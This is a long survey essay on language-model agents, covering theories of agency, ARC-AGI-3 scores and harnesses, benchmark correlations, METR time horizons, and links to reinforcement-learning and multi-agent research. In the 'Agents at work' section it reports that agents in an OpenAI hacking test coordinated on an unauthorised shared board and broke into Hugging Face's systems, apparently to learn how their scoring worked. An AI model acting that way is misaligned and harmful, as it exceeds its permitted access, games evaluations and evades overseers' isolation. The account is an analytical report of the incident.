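Some philosophers hold that no experiment of this kind could show agency in a language model, because of how such models come to have goals. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets three conditions for agency. The system must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must generate its own norms, so that things can go well or badly for it. And it must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, rather than just being driven by them.

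Their example is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane and chemical machinery that make it a separate thing. Sugar keeps this process going and poison stops it, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, and it swims accordingly. A person's habits can play the same role at a higher level. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher has standards that come from keeping up that way of life.

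Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails every criterion, though it fails the last only partly. People build it and keep it running. A loss function and human ratings set its norms from outside, and nothing is at stake for it when it makes a mistake. It acts only in response to a prompt, although they accept that a harness with memory and tools makes it less passive. They call its behaviour "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote with purposes, but they don't consider it purposeful.

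Barandiaran and Almendros aim this argument at language models, but it applies almost as strongly to the agents Sutton prefers. AlphaZero doesn't build or maintain itself, and its programmers supplied the norm that winning is good. OaK would do better in one respect, because everything an OaK agent did would change its weights, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros complain that a language model's own activity leaves no trace on it. But OaK's norms would still rest on a reward that someone else wrote. Even a robot rewarded for recharging its battery would only partly qualify. Its continued operation would depend on its behaviour, but it would not produce the parts it kept running.

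On this account, a bacterium's norms come from what it has to do now to keep existing, whatever its ancestors went through. A reward function has no such connection to whether the program survives, so natural selection did not give the bacterium goals in the way a programmer gives a program a reward. The condition is coherent, but hardly any artificial system meets it, and an engineer who wants a reliable booking agent has no reason to build one that does.

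*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets a more permissive standard for agency, deliberately requiring neither life nor consciousness. In their view, every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". An agent must then develop new goals through its own history, its changing repertoire of actions and its environment. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from others to crack nuts with a stone, and may then start trying to crack all kinds of objects.

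Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language-model agents did not yet meet this standard, but that the components existed, and they suggested combining two systems. The first was a 2023 simulation of a small town in which characters run by ChatGPT remembered what happened to them and changed their plans accordingly. When one character organised a Valentine's party, others heard about it and decided to go. The characters met the standard inside the simulation, which is far simpler than the real world. The second system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to carry out real chemical experiments, but it had a fixed set of tools and started afresh with every request.

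Reinforcement-learning agents also differ in whether they meet this standard. A finished chess program with fixed weights fails because its goal will always be to win. MAGELLAN's agent develops new skills but takes its goals from a list. OaK would probably pass if it worked, since its subproblems would depend on its experience. Voyager also has a strong claim to pass, at least within Minecraft, because its history and growing library both affect which tasks come next. Passing depends on having a lasting memory and a way of generating goals from it, which developers can add to a language model or to a network that starts from random weights.

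Even the bacterium meets only one of the two standards. Barandiaran and Almendros treat it as a model case of agency, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms act on their individual experience, because their responses to light, for example, seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are.

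## Agent performance across model generations and in use

If progress in language models helps build agents, agents should improve as the models inside them do. Most tests of agents reveal little about goals because the instructions state what to achieve, such as fixing a particular software bug. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In the six months after its release, the best official score by a language model rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent.

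### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's games, each of which shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, such as flowers and keys, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Knowledge of other games should therefore help very little, and there are no pictures of keys to trigger a collecting habit like GPT-OSS-20B's.

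ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a public game called ls20, in which the player has to take a symbol across a map to another object, changing the symbol on the way until the two match. A new player sees only coloured shapes and has to work this out by moving around.

Every game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work, while later ones combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It also ran players that chose moves at random through the levels to make sure that luck would rarely be enough to pass any level after the first.

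The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the games test, along with exploring, modelling the environment and planning. But it tells every model in the prompt that it is playing a game and adds "Your goal is to win." The model is therefore given a final goal without being told what winning involves. An agent that does well has inferred what a designer wanted and chosen its own experiments and subgoals along the way, but it hasn't chosen its final goal.

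### Scoring by action efficiency

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person seeing the game for the first time. For each level it is

(actions a person needed / actions the agent needed)²

Each agent is compared with the middle performer among the people who completed the level, or the third-best of four. If that person needed 10 actions, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100 percent, one that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. An agent that needs fewer actions than the person can score above 100 percent on a level, up to a cap of 115 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

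Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the person on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10 percent. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times as many actions as the person on a level. Finishing just before that limit earns 4 percent of the level's credit.

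These rules make scores hard to interpret at first. An agent that finished every level with a quarter more actions than the person would score only 64 percent. On the main hidden set of 55 games, an agent could score 0.5 percent by completing the first level of about four games at human speed and no other levels.

Counting actions also puts systems that start with no knowledge at a disadvantage, because they must use actions to learn, while people bring years of experience with objects and space to their first game. The foundation intends this, since it defines intelligence as learning a new skill efficiently. But Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to win in the long run, and the test measures only early learning because it stops an agent after five times the human number of actions.

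### From a small network to language models

In July and August 2025, before the full set of games existed, the foundation held a month-long preview contest with three public games for practice and three hidden ones for scoring. StochasticGoose, a small network from the company Tufa Labs, won. It learned by trial and error which actions would change the picture, so it explored more efficiently than it would have by clicking at random. In one public game it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing, then learned which parts of the screen responded and focused on those.

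| Entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network, trial and error | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a specialised notation | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states and a learned value model | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero | Random play and a language model that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
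| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

Two more entries without language models scored 3.64 and 2.24 percent. Blind Squirrel took second prize even though Fluxonian scored higher, presumably because teams competed on levels completed, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*.

The entries that used language models completed fewer levels but made far fewer moves. Dividing each entry's total moves by the levels it completed gives about 14,000 moves per level for StochasticGoose, 2,400 for Fluxonian and 1,400 for Play Zero. These averages are rough because they include moves on levels the agents never finished. The foundation also admitted that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search", which would have favoured an agent that could make a quarter of a million moves.

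In the preview, a simple learner with no knowledge from text beat the language models, which was good evidence that they weren't yet much use for this kind of task.

The 2026 contest awarded its first round of prizes at the end of June, and ARC Prize reported that all three winning programs ran on language models. Tufa Labs won first place again, this time with a program called The Duck. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an Alibaba model small enough to run locally. The Duck turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model reasons about them, writes and runs code, takes an action and looks at the result. When the record of the game gets too long, the program drops the oldest messages. The other two winning programs give pictures of the board to Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and prompt it for the next few moves.

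Tufa Labs credited its improvement to better base models and to the model's ability to use images as well as text. The team's hand-built tools made the results worse. The third-placed program also had features for generating and comparing several possible moves, but its best run had them all switched off. This is what the bitter lesson would predict for hand-built tools, though the general method that won here was a language model.

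A team that had won with a small trial-and-error network, and had prize money at stake, chose a language model for its next attempt, which counts against the claim about usefulness. But this isn't a controlled comparison, and the scores from the two contests can't be compared because the preview had only three hidden games and a preliminary human baseline, while the full benchmark has harder tests against random play. "Base model" also seems to mean the model the program runs on, which may have had much training after pretraining.

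### Scores from March to September 2026

The foundation also tests the leading companies' models itself, on the 55 hidden games without tools. Here are the best scores from successive models in its standard set-up.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear in Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. He noted that the two OpenAI models were only three months apart and that, if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of 2026, but it was saturated sooner.

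ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that Astra turned an unfamiliar game into a short list of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It also reports that, on 96 percent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

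Rules that predict what each action will do are a world model in the sense Sutton prefers. Unless some of the hidden games had leaked, Astra had no description to copy these rules from, so it must have worked them out from the results of its own moves. But as in the experiments with Llama, this learning lasts only as long as the record of the game.

The games are also much tidier than most settings where people want to use agents. ARC Prize points out that the games involve no chance and each has a definite end. An agent finds out at once when it has completed a level, but someone who asks an agent to improve a company's customer service can't give it such a signal.

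#### What the model is allowed to remember

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness has the same minimal design for every company's models. After each move, it discards the model's private reasoning and carries over only the written reply, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long game instead of cutting them off.

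| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A likely explanation is that a model in the Standard harness has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes on every turn, so thinking harder each time helps. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning has much less to reconstruct. The Provider Adapter run at high effort cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

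On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Many news reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which is unfair because Astra got that score on a different harness. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's own harness, which retained the reasoning and condensed old text, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. Its overall score rose to 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra therefore leads its predecessor by a wide margin whether or not the harness keeps their reasoning.

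François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts settings of this kind if they weren't developed for the benchmark and are available to every customer. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the games. The foundation had tested one such harness, which researchers had designed around a few public games, with Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the score was 0 with or without it. Much of the skill in the first result evidently came from the people who wrote the harness.

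Memory settings don't supply a strategy in this way, but they show that a score depends on both the model and the harness. They also give some support to Sutton's emphasis on keeping what one has learned. Astra's best score fell by more than a third when it could keep only the notes it wrote. But keeping more text restored its performance without any change to the weights, at least in games that people can finish in about 20 minutes.

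#### Did the companies train for these games?

A company could raise its ARC-AGI-3 score by generating thousands of similar games and training a model on them, without making the model much better at unfamiliar tasks in general. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use static puzzles made of coloured grids. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 one of these puzzles as a table of numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning, so it had probably seen a lot of this material in training.

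Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder considers it plausible but unconfirmed that Anthropic trained it on similar puzzles. The article cites results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with the model having learned a good deal about the genre, but a few games on one person's benchmark can't establish how Anthropic trained it.

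Astra's score rose eightfold on ARC-AGI-3, but its results on other tests were uneven. TNW reported that, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored no higher on a general index than the model it replaced. It improved on long office tasks but got worse on some others, including scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

The foundation tries to guard against training on the hidden games themselves. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the companies whose models the foundation tests agree not to retain any data, but some leakage is still possible. The foundation also compares scores on public and hidden games, because a shrinking gap could be a sign of leakage. The expected gap is unclear, since the April paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones and the testing policy describes them as harder. The official scores come from single runs, so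 differences of a point or two mean little.

### Do agent skills rise with other skills?

If a model's results on language, mathematics and knowledge tests predict how well it acts, that is evidence that language models and agents are not separate problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has calculated how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

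The gap between the last two figures is small, which suggests that models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. But the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for agents, so the figure of 0.68 is not a correlation between language skills and agent skills.

A bigger problem is that two skills can correlate across models just because both improved over time. If developers worked separately on models' French and their chess, and improved both a little every year, the newest model would be best at both and the oldest worst, so the correlation would be 1 even if neither skill helped the other. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when the benchmarks cover models from many years.

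#### Predicting how long a task an agent can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agent performance more directly. It records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025.

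Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested whether a model's results on other benchmarks could predict its horizon. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the formula

score of model m on benchmark b = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50 percent when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

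The capability number predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Their fitted formula is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65, which gives time horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours, close to METR's figures. One test of hard science questions, which requires no actions, predicted horizons with an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, did not help predict them, which is surprising because it is so similar to METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues had few models with both a benchmark score and a time horizon for many of these comparisons, so the figures for single benchmarks are unreliable.

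This result shows that one can often guess how well a model will perform as an agent from tests that don't require it to take actions. It has the same weakness as the rank correlations, because newer models did better on almost everything.

A four-hour horizon in METR's measurements means that an agent fails half of the four-hour tasks, which would be unacceptable in many jobs. METR also measures horizons only on tasks with clear success criteria. In March 2026, it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and recent agents have come close to that limit or reached it. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The measurements are therefore of little use for judging whether the growth has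 continued since the spring.

#### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method looks for weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, which Epoch AI calls general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. The benchmarks that mattered most in it, from science questions to software repair, all had positive weights.

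The second weighted sum of benchmark scores gave high positive weights mainly to agent benchmarks, such as doing office work in a simulated company and operating a desktop computer. Video understanding and very difficult mathematics had negative weights. This sum is constructed to be unrelated to general capability. The five models that scored highest on it were Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

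Agent skill may therefore include a component that general capability doesn't capture. The component was only borderline significant, and it may reflect one company's priorities more than anything about acting. But it fits Sutton's view slightly better than a single general ability would.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the dominant first component. All these tasks may depend on one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees the second component as weak evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests that heavy spending on specialised training environments would be stronger evidence, though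 companies might also buy these environments because skills learned in them transfer well.

These correlations would be strong evidence against the claim about usefulness only if the first explanation were correct. If developers improve each ability separately, a company could release better agents and better writers in the same year without either improvement contributing to the other.

### Why the trends can't isolate pretraining

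A more basic problem with all these records is that "language model" no longer means a system trained only to predict text. Companies pretrain a model and then use reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and, increasingly, tasks in which the model acts as an agent. When a new model does better at ARC-AGI-3, it may have had better pretraining or more reinforcement learning. It may also reason for longer before each move, or its harness may give it better memory. The score rose eighteenfold in the three months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scores don't show which of these changes was responsible.

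Some evidence suggests that pretraining alone wasn't enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without step-by-step reasoning still performed poorly in March 2026 even on ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest benchmark in the series, although they were far larger than the models of 2019. Scores began to rise quickly only with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. This favors Sutton's side, because the improvement came when models began to learn from rewards.

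But the same paper also treats pretraining as essential. It argues that reasoning models can automate work in a field only if pretraining has given them enough knowledge of the field and there is an exact way to check the answers. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make such knowledge of little use, and the foundation took the scores below 1 percent as a sign of this limit. Astra's score suggests either that the limit was less strict than the foundation thought or that companies had found ways to include this kind of game in training.

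A cleaner test would take pretrained models from several generations, give each the same practice on agent tasks, and compare them on games they had never seen. Only a few companies have the models and computing power to do this with leading systems. In the closest experiment so far, Shen and colleagues found that better pretraining of small chess networks still led to better play after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

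Which training stage produced the gains matters less for the claim about the starting point. Every leading system in these records began from a language model, and systems of this kind went from almost no success at finding hidden goals to a high rate of success within six months. Anyone who expected them to stall at such tasks has to explain this improvement. The records include no results for a system like OaK, because nobody has been able to build one.

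### Agents at work

Agents in use have more room to do things nobody asked for than agents in benchmarks, which stop when the agent wins or runs out of moves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its account on 26 August. The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 took part in the attack.

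METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers. This wasn't part of their assignment, but it could help them with it, since an agent that understands the scoring can score higher.

That makes it most likely a step toward a goal the agents had been given, but one that no one had permitted. Unlike the models that responded to written scenarios, these agents acted on real systems. Hundreds of them worked toward the same unassigned aim, which is hard to describe as text prediction without also mentioning what the text was for. The incident doesn't show that they valued the information for its own sake. It also doesn't bear on the claim about goals, because these agents had been trained far beyond pretraining, and learning from rewards may itself encourage an interest in how rewards are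 calculated.

In research, by contrast, people want agents to find worthwhile aims. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI said that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but the figures aren't especially flattering. They describe a division of labour in which people choose the questions and agents do much of the work.

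In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 more open research questions, taken from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy. Still, the agents could evidently run a project from start to finish without producing something that experts on the question would accept. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's model.

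## What the two research communities share and where they part

Many of the methods that turn a language model into an agent came from people working on video games and simulated robots. Agent researchers have also adopted methods from language-model research, and some researchers have worked in both areas. But researchers in an older field, which has studied software agents since the 1980s, complain that the builders of language-model agents ignore their work. Several well-known researchers are also trying to build agents that aren't based on language models.

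### Methods that crossed over

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust a policy directly, making each action more or less likely depending on how well things went afterwards. Ronald Williams published an early one, REINFORCE, in 1992. In 2017, John Schulman and others at OpenAI introduced PPO, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, keeps PPO's limit on updates. Alec Radford, one of PPO's five authors, was lead author of the first GPT paper a year later.

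Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind looked for a way to train agents on goals that are hard to write down as a reward, such as doing a good backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one in each pair. A network then learned to score clips so that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula predicts that the person will choose A 73 percent of the time. The scores then served as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which the person made in less than an hour.

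In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and others at OpenAI replaced the clips with pieces of text and used PPO to train GPT-2. Their summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, possibly because the raters were judging summaries by simple rules of thumb. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method.

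In this case, research on agents helped language models, whereas the claim about usefulness is that language research helps agents. The transformer is a better example. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation, and it later became the network in Decision Transformer and many robot controllers. In 2019, Emilio Parisotto and colleagues at DeepMind found that the standard transformer was hard to train by reinforcement learning, and they had to rearrange its layers and add gates before it learned reliably. By 2022, DeepMind had trained a single transformer, Gato, to imitate recordings of 604 tasks, including playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them.

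Both communities use the algorithm PPO, but that doesn't mean they study the same problem, just as astronomers and insurers can both use linear regression for different purposes. A robot trained with PPO has to learn what its movements do. When PPO trains a chatbot on people's ratings, each action is a token, and its only immediate effect is to make the text one token longer. The chatbot doesn't have to learn how its surroundings respond, though it still has to learn what the raters like.

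This difference affects which algorithm works best. In 2024, Arash Ahmadian and colleagues found that simple methods based on REINFORCE trained chatbots better than PPO did. They argued that a pretrained model starts out much better than a random robot policy, so it doesn't need most of PPO's protection against unstable updates. The two problems become more alike when a language model runs commands or searches the web, because it then doesn't know the result of an action until it comes back.

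The shared history makes it hard to deny that the two groups can learn from each other, but it is only weak evidence about whether an agent needs a language model. An agent can use a transformer without using anything a language model learned from text. Decision Transformer, for example, started from random weights.

### The complaint from multi-agent research

Reinforcement learning is only one branch of research on agents. Another, known as autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, studies how programs can pursue goals while cooperating, competing and negotiating with each other. By the late 1990s this field had its own conferences, programming languages and standards for messages between agents. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that companies now sell the field's old ideas under new names. One of his examples is a smart home that IBM presents as "agentic AI",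 in which separate agents control the thermostat, lights and appliances to save energy. He points out that researchers in his field would call this a multi-agent system.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the newer systems often lack what the older field had learned, so the dispute is about more than names. In many of these systems, a central program controls when each language model responds, and the models take turns or work in parallel without affecting each other. Real organisations are less orderly. For example, an agent may receive new data while it is still processing the last batch, and must then store it or ask the sender to wait. Computer scientists have studied such problems for decades.

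La Malfa and colleagues also cite a survey that traced 37 percent of failures in groups of language-model agents to poor coordination or agents working at cross purposes. They acknowledge the reply that a central program is enough for most practical jobs and that companies have good reasons to prefer simple designs. That reply seems fair for a team of agents inside one company, but less convincing when agents from different companies must deal with each other, because no central program controls them all.

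#### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The older field's best-known design, belief-desire-intention (BDI), shows what researchers in that field think is missing. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. A BDI agent arranging a trip to a conference might store the following.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | The conference starts at 14:00. Flight A arrives at 11:00 and costs €120. |
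| Desires | Arrive on time. Spend little. Get a window seat. |
| Intention | Buy a seat on flight A. |
| Plan | Check the passport, reserve the seat, pay. |

In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from what it observes, works out which desires it could now satisfy, commits to some of them as intentions, and takes the next step of a plan. Botti explains that the agent keeps an intention until it achieves it, finds it impossible, or adopts a more important goal that overrides it.

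Suppose flight B now appears at €85 but arrives at 15:00. The agent adds this to its beliefs and continues with flight A, because a cheaper flight that arrives late meets none of the conditions for dropping the intention. If flight A sells out, the intention becomes impossible to carry out. The agent drops it but keeps the desire to arrive on time, and looks for another flight.

A language model with a good prompt might act exactly as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent does, but its commitment, if it has one, is only text among other text, and no rule determines when it lapses. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe an agent that first books someone a return flight after the last session of a conference. The next time, it books one for the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. A more careful prompt would prevent this particular mistake, but the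 user has to anticipate it. In a BDI agent, an engineer can inspect the stored intention, trace each action back to it and check the conditions for dropping it.

The older field also made distinctions in its messages that ordinary language can blur. In another of Dignum and Dignum's examples, you want to avoid a visitor, so you have your software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. You want an answer only if the host's agent already knows, because it would be awkward if it asked the visitor and mentioned who wanted to know. Formal languages for agents have separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out.

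But BDI leaves out most of what language models supply. It has no account of where beliefs come from or how to invent a plan, and engineers usually had to write a library of plans by hand. Botti concedes that GPT-4's ability to break an arbitrary instruction into steps is a leap beyond agents that know only a fixed library. Dignum and Dignum admit that their field "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using a language model for particular parts, such as the practical details of a complicated action. They therefore accept a version of the claim about the starting point but reject the claim about usefulness, since they consider the language model useful for those parts.

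Some researchers have already built such hybrids. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe NatBDI, which keeps its beliefs and plans in English. A language-processing model checks whether the beliefs imply that a plan is suitable, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over when no plan fits. Another hybrid, ChatBDI, uses a language model to update its beliefs and choose its intentions. Bădică and colleagues conclude that people are reinterpreting the older ideas rather than discarding them.

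A BDI agent's goals are also given to it, because a programmer writes them or the rules that produce them. The design specifies how to keep a goal and when to abandon it, which would help with the goal drift that Arike and colleagues measured. It doesn't account for how a machine could come to have an aim of its own.

#### Inheritance or reinvention?

Surveys of language-model agents often acknowledge the older field. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) introduces multi-agent systems as an established area of research on coordination, and presents conversation between language models as a new way to build such systems. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) traces its subject to symbolic reasoning, robotics and multi-agent modelling, and describes it as both recent and based on decades of research. However, its literature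 search excluded multi-agent work without language models. This was a sensible way to limit a long survey, but a newcomer who relies on it will find few of the older results.

Paper counts give a rough idea of how far apart the fields are. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 recent works that explicitly dealt with language-model agents acting asynchronously, meaning without taking turns. They compare this with a list of over 1,400 articles on language-model agents, but they didn't check all of those articles for the topic, so the two numbers don't give a reliable percentage. They also report that the large companies' guides to building agents cite only machine-learning research.

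In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) searched a database of publications for phrases typical of three periods. They give their figures as papers per 100,000 in computer science.

| Phrase | Peak year | Papers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 2003 | 43.6 |
| "Semantic web service" | 2008 | 142.5 |
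| "Agentic AI" | 2026 (January to May) | 806.6 |

FIPA ACL was a standard language for messages between agents, and semantic web services were online services with descriptions that programs could read. These are narrow technical terms, while "agentic AI" can describe almost any product that takes actions, so the table exaggerates the difference in size. The table also counts words rather than citations, so it can't show whether a paper that uses the new phrase builds carefully on work from 1995. Citation counts would be imperfect too, because a paper may cite that work only in passing.

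*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares the mechanisms of ten older designs, including BDI, with those of eight general platforms for language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. In Soar, an architecture from the 1980s, a program that can't decide between actions sets up a smaller problem to resolve the choice, then saves the solution as a new rule. Some modern agents recover from failed tool calls in a comparable way, but with a different internal organisation. Fan and Lan found that developers of modern agents had often arrived at such mechanisms independently, with no documented borrowing.

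When two groups arrive at the same solution without copying, this suggests that they face the same problem, whereas a shared algorithm does not. Builders of language-model agents needed memory, plans and ways to recover from errors because anything that acts over many steps needs them. Fan and Lan's evidence is provisional, since they coded the mechanisms themselves without an independent check. They also report that modern agents have yet to fully integrate some features with the rest of their control systems, including lasting intentions with clear conditions for reconsidering them.

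Both fields have also developed ways to separate an agent from the things it uses. In the older field's agents-and-artifacts approach, a shared document could be an "artifact" with fixed operations, such as writing text or locking a section, and agents could check whether a section was locked. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to find and use outside tools. Bădică and colleagues point out that an older agent selects an operation from a plan that someone wrote, while a language model reads a tool's description and works out how to use it. The newer approach adapts better to unfamiliar tools but is harder to verify.

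Some of the criticism appears where language-model researchers will see it, which helps. La Malfa and colleagues, for example, presented theirs at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Silver and Sutton's programme

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn mainly by acting. David Silver had led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The paper predicts that data from agents' own experience will eventually dwarf everything people have written. The proposed agents would learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They would use sensors and controls as well as words, and plan by predicting what their actions would cause.

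These agents would get their rewards from measured results. Suppose an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone bakes it. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a better cake that the expert wrongly expects to be bad. It can if the reward comes from people who have eaten the cake. This is a good argument against relying entirely on such ratings, but not against pretraining, because a language model can also learn from whether people liked the cake.

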